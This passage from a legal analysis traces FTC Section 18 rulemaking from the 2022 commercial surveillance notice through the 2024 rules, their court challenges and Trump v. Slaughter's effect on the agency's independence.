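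The public had until November 21, 2022, to comment, a month longer than originally planned, according to EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*. The FTC received about 11,000 comments.

### The Republican case

Wilson and Phillips thought Congress should decide the country's privacy policy. A privacy law has to settle how much to burden small businesses and free services that depend on advertising, whether people can sue, and whether stricter state laws stay in force. These are choices between competing interests, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. The FTC also could not settle all of them, because it cannot give people a new right to sue under the FTC Act.

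Congress also seemed closer to acting than it had been for years. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Khan said the FTC would reconsider the need for a rule if Congress passed a privacy law, according to Mondaq's *The Federal Trade Commission Intent on Regulating Commercial Surveillance*. Wilson worried that opponents of the bill would use the FTC's project as an excuse to block it. The bill never reached a vote in the full House, but it is hard to blame the FTC for that because the bill's sponsors already faced a dispute over state laws.

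Wilson voted no in August 2022, although she had been open to a Section 18 privacy rule in 2021. She agreed that consumers often lacked the information to make good choices about their data, and the FTC cited one of her speeches on that point. Her main reason for voting no was the House bill, but she also still objected to the July 2021 procedures and did not trust Khan to keep a rule within the limits of the statute.

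The dissenters also had a strong objection to the notice's breadth. The FTC defined "commercial surveillance" as the collection, analysis, retention, transfer or monetization of consumer data, which would cover a bakery that keeps a list of customers' birthdays. The agency also counted workers and businesses as consumers and asked about possible competition rules. Millar and Marshall (2022), two lawyers writing for businesses, called the notice "broad and complex."

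Phillips argued that the notice might violate the FTC Act because it was too vague about the FTC's objectives and alternatives for the public or Congress to tell what rule might follow, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. A business could hardly comment usefully if the rule could be anything from a password standard to a ban on targeted advertising. He also objected that the FTC was considering limits on practices it had never challenged as unfair or deceptive.

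The majority could reply that an ANPR is supposed to come early, and that the public would get another chance to comment once the FTC proposed exact text. That probably answers much of the legal objection, but not the practical one, which is that the FTC had asked about nearly every use of personal data with a small staff and perhaps two years before a presidential election. A notice limited to hiring and credit algorithms would have had a better chance of becoming a rule.

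### Discrimination and major questions

The FTC Act does not mention discrimination, but Slaughter and her allies argued that the general test for unfairness Congress wrote into it covers discrimination. If a lender charges a borrower more because of race, the borrower loses money, usually can't tell, and gets nothing in return. In October 2022 the FTC used this argument against Passport, a group of car dealerships that it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. Passport settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

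Opponents reply that Congress addresses discrimination through specific laws, which name the protected groups and set out the defenses. They think it would be strange if the FTC had held a general power over discrimination all along. They also worry about disparate impact, where a neutral practice affects one group more than another without anyone intending it. Many algorithmic disparities arise this way.

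In September 2023 a federal court in Texas accepted a similar argument against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose power over unfair practices is worded almost the same as the FTC's. The decision showed that at least some judges would be skeptical, though it did not bind the FTC and relied partly on the fact that the bureau's statute treats discrimination and unfairness separately.

The Texas court also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court had applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* six weeks before the FTC issued the ANPR, and Wilson cited the case in her dissent. A single rule for all commercial data would be an obvious target for a challenge under the doctrine. The FTC's supporters could answer that Section 18 expressly authorizes rules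 on unfair and deceptive practices, and that the agency had brought privacy cases for more than two decades. That answer is fairly good for a rule on familiar practices, but weaker for one that changed how most of the internet makes money. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which made any ambitious rule riskier.

The hypothetical testing rule could avoid some of this trouble if it focused on accuracy. An algorithm that confuses one applicant with another harms people of any race, and the FTC would not need a theory of discrimination to act against it. But a rule focused on accuracy would leave out much of what Slaughter wanted.

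### What happened to the notice

The FTC never proposed a rule based on the ANPR. Khan's majority had not done so when Republicans took control of the agency in January 2025. The federal regulatory agenda published in September 2025 still listed the project. In January 2026, the FTC's consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, said the agency had no plans for a rule on AI. The August 2026 agenda does not list the project.

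The FTC does not appear to have formally closed the proceeding. The agenda is only a planning document, so removing an entry doesn't withdraw a notice, and Section 18 sets no deadline for moving from an ANPR to a proposed rule. A later majority could try to build on the 2022 notice, but issuing a new one would probably be wiser, since opponents would argue that the old notice was outdated as well as too vague.

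## What happened to the rules made under the 2021 procedures

While the notice on data stalled, the FTC finished four other Section 18 rules in 2024. One bans scammers from posing as government agencies or businesses. The others concern fake reviews, hidden fees for hotels and live-event tickets, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The first three are in force, but a federal appeals court struck down the cancellation rule in July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with it.

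| | Impersonation | Fake reviews | Hidden fees | Subscription cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANPR | Dec. 23, 2021 | Fall 2022 | Oct. 20, 2022 | Oct. 2, 2019 |
| NPRM | Oct. 17, 2022 | July 31, 2023 | Nov. 9, 2023 | April 24, 2023 |
| Informal hearing | May 4, 2023 | Feb. 13, 2024 | Spring 2024 | Jan. 16 to Feb. 14, 2024 |
| Final rule | March 1, 2024 | Aug. 22, 2024 | Dec. 17, 2024 | Nov. 15, 2024 |
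| Vote | 3–0, all Democrats | 5–0, three Democrats and two Republicans | 4–1, one Republican against | 3–2, both Republicans against |
| Years from ANPR | 2.2 | Nearly 2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Years from NPRM | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Status | In force | In force | In force | Struck down July 8, 2025 |

The final dates are Federal Register publication dates, except in the fees column, which runs from the FTC's announcement of the project to the Commission's final vote. Khan cited that announcement in her statement on the rule. Gordon, Sansom and McKennie, three lawyers who advise advertisers, put the whole fake reviews proceeding at nearly two years.

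Only the cancellation rule split the Commission on its merits. No Republican was in office for the impersonation vote. Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, the two Republicans who joined soon afterwards, supported the fake reviews rule, which passed 5–0 according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC issues final rule to fight fake product reviews* (2024). Ferguson cast the only vote against the fees rule, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC Bans Hidden ‘Junk Fees’ for Hotels and Concert Tickets* (2024) reported. He thought a lame-duck majority should stop making rules, but wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that he did not object to the rule's merits or its compliance with Section 18. It may have helped that the FTC had narrowed the fees rule to two industries, after first proposing to cover goods and services of every kind.

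### How fast they were

The majority had promised timely rules in 2021, and the three new rules of 2024 were quick by earlier standards. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, found that seven earlier Section 18 rules took an average of 5.57 years from proposal to publication. By roughly the same measure, the 2024 rules took between 1.1 and 1.4 years.

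The cancellation rule amended an older rule, so it is better compared with the nine amendments in the same study. They took an average of 5.26 years, counted from the ANPR where Lubbers listed one. The cancellation rule was hardly any faster, taking 5.1 years from its ANPR. The FTC spent about three and a half of those years getting from the ANPR to a proposed text, a stage that the 2021 changes barely affected.

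The new procedures may not explain much of the speed. Lubbers found that in the 1970s the FTC issued a home insulation rule in 1.8 years and the Eyeglass Rule in 2.4. The shorter process also still had slow stretches. The impersonation hearing lasted a single afternoon, with no cross-examination, yet the final rule appeared ten months later. The staff report and 60-day comment period that the majority abolished would probably have added only months to each rule, while the new rules took about four years less than the old average.

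A likelier explanation, though only an inference, is that Khan's majority badly wanted these rules, chose to regulate practices that few people defend, and knew that an election could end its control of the agency. This explanation fits the majority's own account of why rulemaking slowed in the 1980s.

The averages cover only finished rules. Lubbers found six early proceedings that ran for an average of 8.66 years without producing a rule, and the FTC has not proposed one in the more than four years since its 2022 notice on data. Section 18 also remained slower than ordinary notice and comment, which Congress had allowed for the first children's online privacy rule. The FTC issued that rule 190 days after proposing it.

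None of the four rules deals with data abuses in Slaughter's sense. They address AI mainly as a tool for fraud. The fake reviews rule, for example, covers AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist, according to *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials*, a notice from ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies. Determining whether an algorithm treats job or loan applicants fairly is a different and much harder problem.

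### Who presided at the hearings

Khan's FTC used administrative law judges for all four hearings, although Wilson and Phillips had feared that a chair would choose a friendly official to run them. D. Michael Chappell, the FTC's chief judge, presided over the impersonation hearing, according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). He would have been the natural choice under the old system too. For the hearing on subscriptions, Khan appointed Carol Fox Foelak, a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the FTC's *Negative Option Rule*. She appointed Foelak again for fake reviews and chose Jay Himes, an FTC judge, for hidden fees.

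The choice of Himes comes closest to what the dissenters had in mind. The Commission had made him a judge only in December 2023, by a 3–0 vote, according to *FTC Announces Appointment of Jay L. Himes as New Administrative Law*, Jotup's repost of the agency's announcement. The same three Democrats had proposed the fees rule a month earlier. But Himes had little power over the outcome, because the Commission had found no disputed issues of material fact for him to resolve, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2024).

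Foelak showed that the presiding officer could still be an obstacle. Two trade groups, for the cable and online advertising industries, had proposed twenty disputed issues about the cancellation rule. The Commission rejected them all before the hearing, saying they were mostly "legislative" facts or lacked evidence of a genuine dispute.

At the first session, on January 16, 2024, the groups argued the point again and gave new figures for their costs. Foelak then used the power that the 2021 rules had left with the presiding officer to add two issues of her own: whether the rule would affect the national economy by $100 million or more a year, and how much its recordkeeping and disclosure requirements would cost.

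The advertising group brought in two economists, and the FTC's staff cross-examined them but offered no evidence to rebut them. In *Recommended Decision*, Foelak (2024) found against the agency on the first issue and said the record had too little evidence to settle the second. *FTC Hearing On Fake Review Rule Stressed Compliance Costs* (Edelstein, 2024) reports that in the fake reviews proceeding, Foelak found that the record did not establish whether compliance costs would be minimal.

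The dissenters' fear of hand-picked officers did not come true under Khan. She chose to use judges, but the rules don't require them, and another chair could choose differently. The dissenters' other fear, that the Commission would keep awkward questions off its list, proved more accurate. The Commission found no disputed issues about impersonation, fees or subscriptions, and it was wrong about the most important issue for subscriptions. Foelak did agree that most of the twenty proposals were too general for cross-examination, including those about how common deceptive subscriptions were.

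### The $100 million question

An amendment to an existing rule needs a preliminary regulatory analysis only if the FTC estimates that it will affect the national economy by at least $100 million a year. The cancellation rule was formally an amendment to a 1973 rule about arrangements like book-of-the-month clubs, in which a company sends and bills for goods unless the customer says no. The new version would have covered all subscriptions. In April 2023 the FTC estimated that the amendment's effect would be below that threshold, so it did not prepare the analysis.

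Foelak tested that estimate with the FTC's own numbers. The agency thought that about 106,000 businesses offered such plans. In its fees proposal, it had put a website developer's wage at $42.11 an hour, the lowest professional rate it listed. At that rate, one hour of work at each business would cost about $4.5 million in total, and 23 hours would cost about $103 million. Foelak thought it clearly unrealistic to expect less than that, since companies would have to change their disclosures, consent forms and cancellation pages.

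The FTC's staff suggested that the experts had not properly accounted for what companies already spent to comply with existing law. Under the experts' most extreme assumption, costs would stay below $100 million only if 80% of the businesses already complied fully with the new rule. Foelak pointed out that such high compliance would be hard to reconcile with the widespread abuses the FTC had cited as its reason for acting.

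The benefits would also have passed the threshold. If the rule helped only half of the country's 134 million households, an average benefit of $1.50 each would be enough. The FTC valued people's free time at $24.40 an hour, so each of those households would reach $1.50 by saving less than four minutes a year.

The Commission accepted Foelak's finding. It published a final regulatory analysis along with the rule but never went back to do the preliminary one.

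### The Eighth Circuit's decision

Because of that omission, a three-judge Eighth Circuit panel unanimously struck down the whole rule on July 8, 2025, in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC had argued that nothing in the statute required a preliminary analysis so late in the process. The judges replied that the FTC could have reissued its proposal with the analysis attached, as agencies often do when a proposal changes. They also worried that an agency could otherwise avoid the requirement by starting with an unrealistically low estimate, though they did not think the FTC had acted in bad faith.

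The FTC's better argument was that the mistake had done no harm. Businesses had already argued about costs at the hearing, and by the FTC's final estimate even the lowest figure for benefits was seven times the highest figure for costs. But a preliminary analysis must also compare the proposal with reasonable alternatives, and the hearing had not included that comparison. The judges held that companies had lost a real chance to persuade the FTC to adopt something less burdensome. They gave some weight to the 3–2 vote and Holyoak's long dissent, which suggested that better arguments might have changed the result.

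The defect was in a step that Congress required and the 2021 revisions kept, so the FTC would very likely have lost under the old procedures too. The strongest criticism of the revisions is that the public would once have had 60 days to comment on Foelak's decision, and someone might have persuaded the agency to fix the problem. That is speculative, and comments could not have replaced the missing analysis.

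The dissenters had specifically predicted that courts would strike down rules because the FTC had limited cross-examination. That did not happen in this case, and Foelak had allowed cross-examination on the issue that decided it. The dissenters were right, however, about how much a procedural mistake could set the FTC back, because the agency had to start again after five years of work.

The agency may have skipped a new proposal and comment period to save several months, a shortcut that led to the loss of the rule. Foelak issued her decision in April 2024, and the extra steps could easily have run past the November election and into a new administration. There is no direct evidence that timing was the reason.

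The judges said the FTC had tried to bring the general standards of Section 5 into the narrower rulemaking process of Section 18, though they did not decide whether the rule was specific enough or whether the practices it covered were prevalent. Any rule on data or algorithms that covers the whole economy could face the same criticism.

### Car dealers and non-competes

Earlier in 2025, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had struck down a rule on bait-and-switch sales and hidden charges by car dealers. The FTC had skipped the ANPR because the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, allows it to use simpler procedures for car dealers than those in Section 18. The judges held that the FTC still needed an ANPR and that skipping it had harmed the dealers, even though they had taken part at every later stage.

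Accounts of the reasoning differ. Orrick says the FTC violated its own regulations, while the Eighth Circuit described the ANPR as a requirement of Section 18 itself. Orrick's account fits the case better, because Congress had plainly relaxed the statutory procedure for these rules. The FTC's Rules of Practice seem to have required an ANPR for any rule that drew its authority from Section 18, with no exception for car dealers. If so, the majority could probably have saved the rule by adding an exception when it revised the Rules of Practice in July 2021, and the defeat owed more to that omission than to the changes it did make.

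The rulemaking group's main competition rule, a ban on most non-compete clauses, also failed. The FTC proposed the ban in January 2023, received over 26,000 comments and issued it in May 2024. A federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide in August 2024, before it took effect. District courts found that the ban exceeded the FTC's authority and was arbitrary and capricious, according to Orrick.

The Commission dropped its appeals in September 2025 by a vote of 3–1, according to the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026. Slaughter, who was briefly back in office that month, probably cast the vote against. The ban relied on the FTC's disputed power over unfair methods of competition, so the 2021 procedures did not contribute to its failure.

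### Section 18 under Republican control

The Republican-led FTC has kept using Section 18, mostly on projects it inherited. In February 2026 it formally removed the cancellation amendments, the car-dealer rule and the non-compete ban from the federal rulebook. On March 11 it started over on subscriptions with a new advance notice of proposed rulemaking. The FTC asked whether to amend the 1973 rule, which parts of the failed version to bring back and whom to exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Gibson Dunn represented some of the businesses that had defeated the cancellation amendments. McDowell, VanDruff and colleagues' *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* (2026) also treats the notice as a fresh start. If the new rule takes as long as the impersonation rule did, it will arrive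 in about May 2028.

The FTC had sent a draft of the notice to the White House in January, because a 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to submit their rules for review. Congress did not include that step in Section 18. The review gives the president's staff a say in the notice before the public sees it.

The August 2026 agenda lists current work on the impersonation and fees rules, along with a proposed rule on claims about how much money people can earn. The entry for the fees rule does not specify which fees the agency is considering. Khan's Commission had already proposed extending the impersonation rule to scammers who pose as private individuals. The FTC held a hearing on that proposal on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

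The extension would also address AI-assisted impersonation, according to Crowell & Moring's *How FTC Consumer Protection May Fare Under Reg Freeze*. It is therefore the closest thing to an AI rule among the agency's current Section 18 projects, but like the 2024 rules, it concerns fraud. The agenda lists no completion date for it.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The president's control over the FTC grew further in June 2026. Trump had removed Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025 with letters that called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and the letters gave none of these reasons. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned to look for other work, which ended his claim.

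Slaughter won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had protected an earlier FTC commissioner. The court of appeals let her return while the case continued. Chief Justice Roberts paused her reinstatement in September 2025, as the ABA Journal reported, and the Supreme Court heard arguments in December.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power," so the president must be able to control it (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Four justices joined the whole opinion (Mayer Brown, 2026). The president can now remove any commissioner, including the chair, for any reason or none.

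The decision does not change the text of Section 18 or the Rules of Practice, so the chair can still choose who runs a hearing. But the chief presiding officer's protection from pressure within the agency matters less now that the president can dismiss the chair at will. A chair who wants to keep the job has a strong reason to choose a presiding officer the White House would like, and would find it harder to appoint an outsider like Foelak, whose findings might defeat a rule the president wanted. This is an inference about incentives, and no hearing since the ruling has tested it.

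The decision also weakens dissent inside the Commission. Holyoak's objections to the cancellation rule did not stop it in 2024, but they helped its opponents win in court. A president who disliked such dissents could now remove their author. No party may hold more than three seats, but a president does not have to fill the other two. The impersonation rule passed while the Republican seats were vacant, and in March 2025 the president showed that he could also empty the other party's seats himself.
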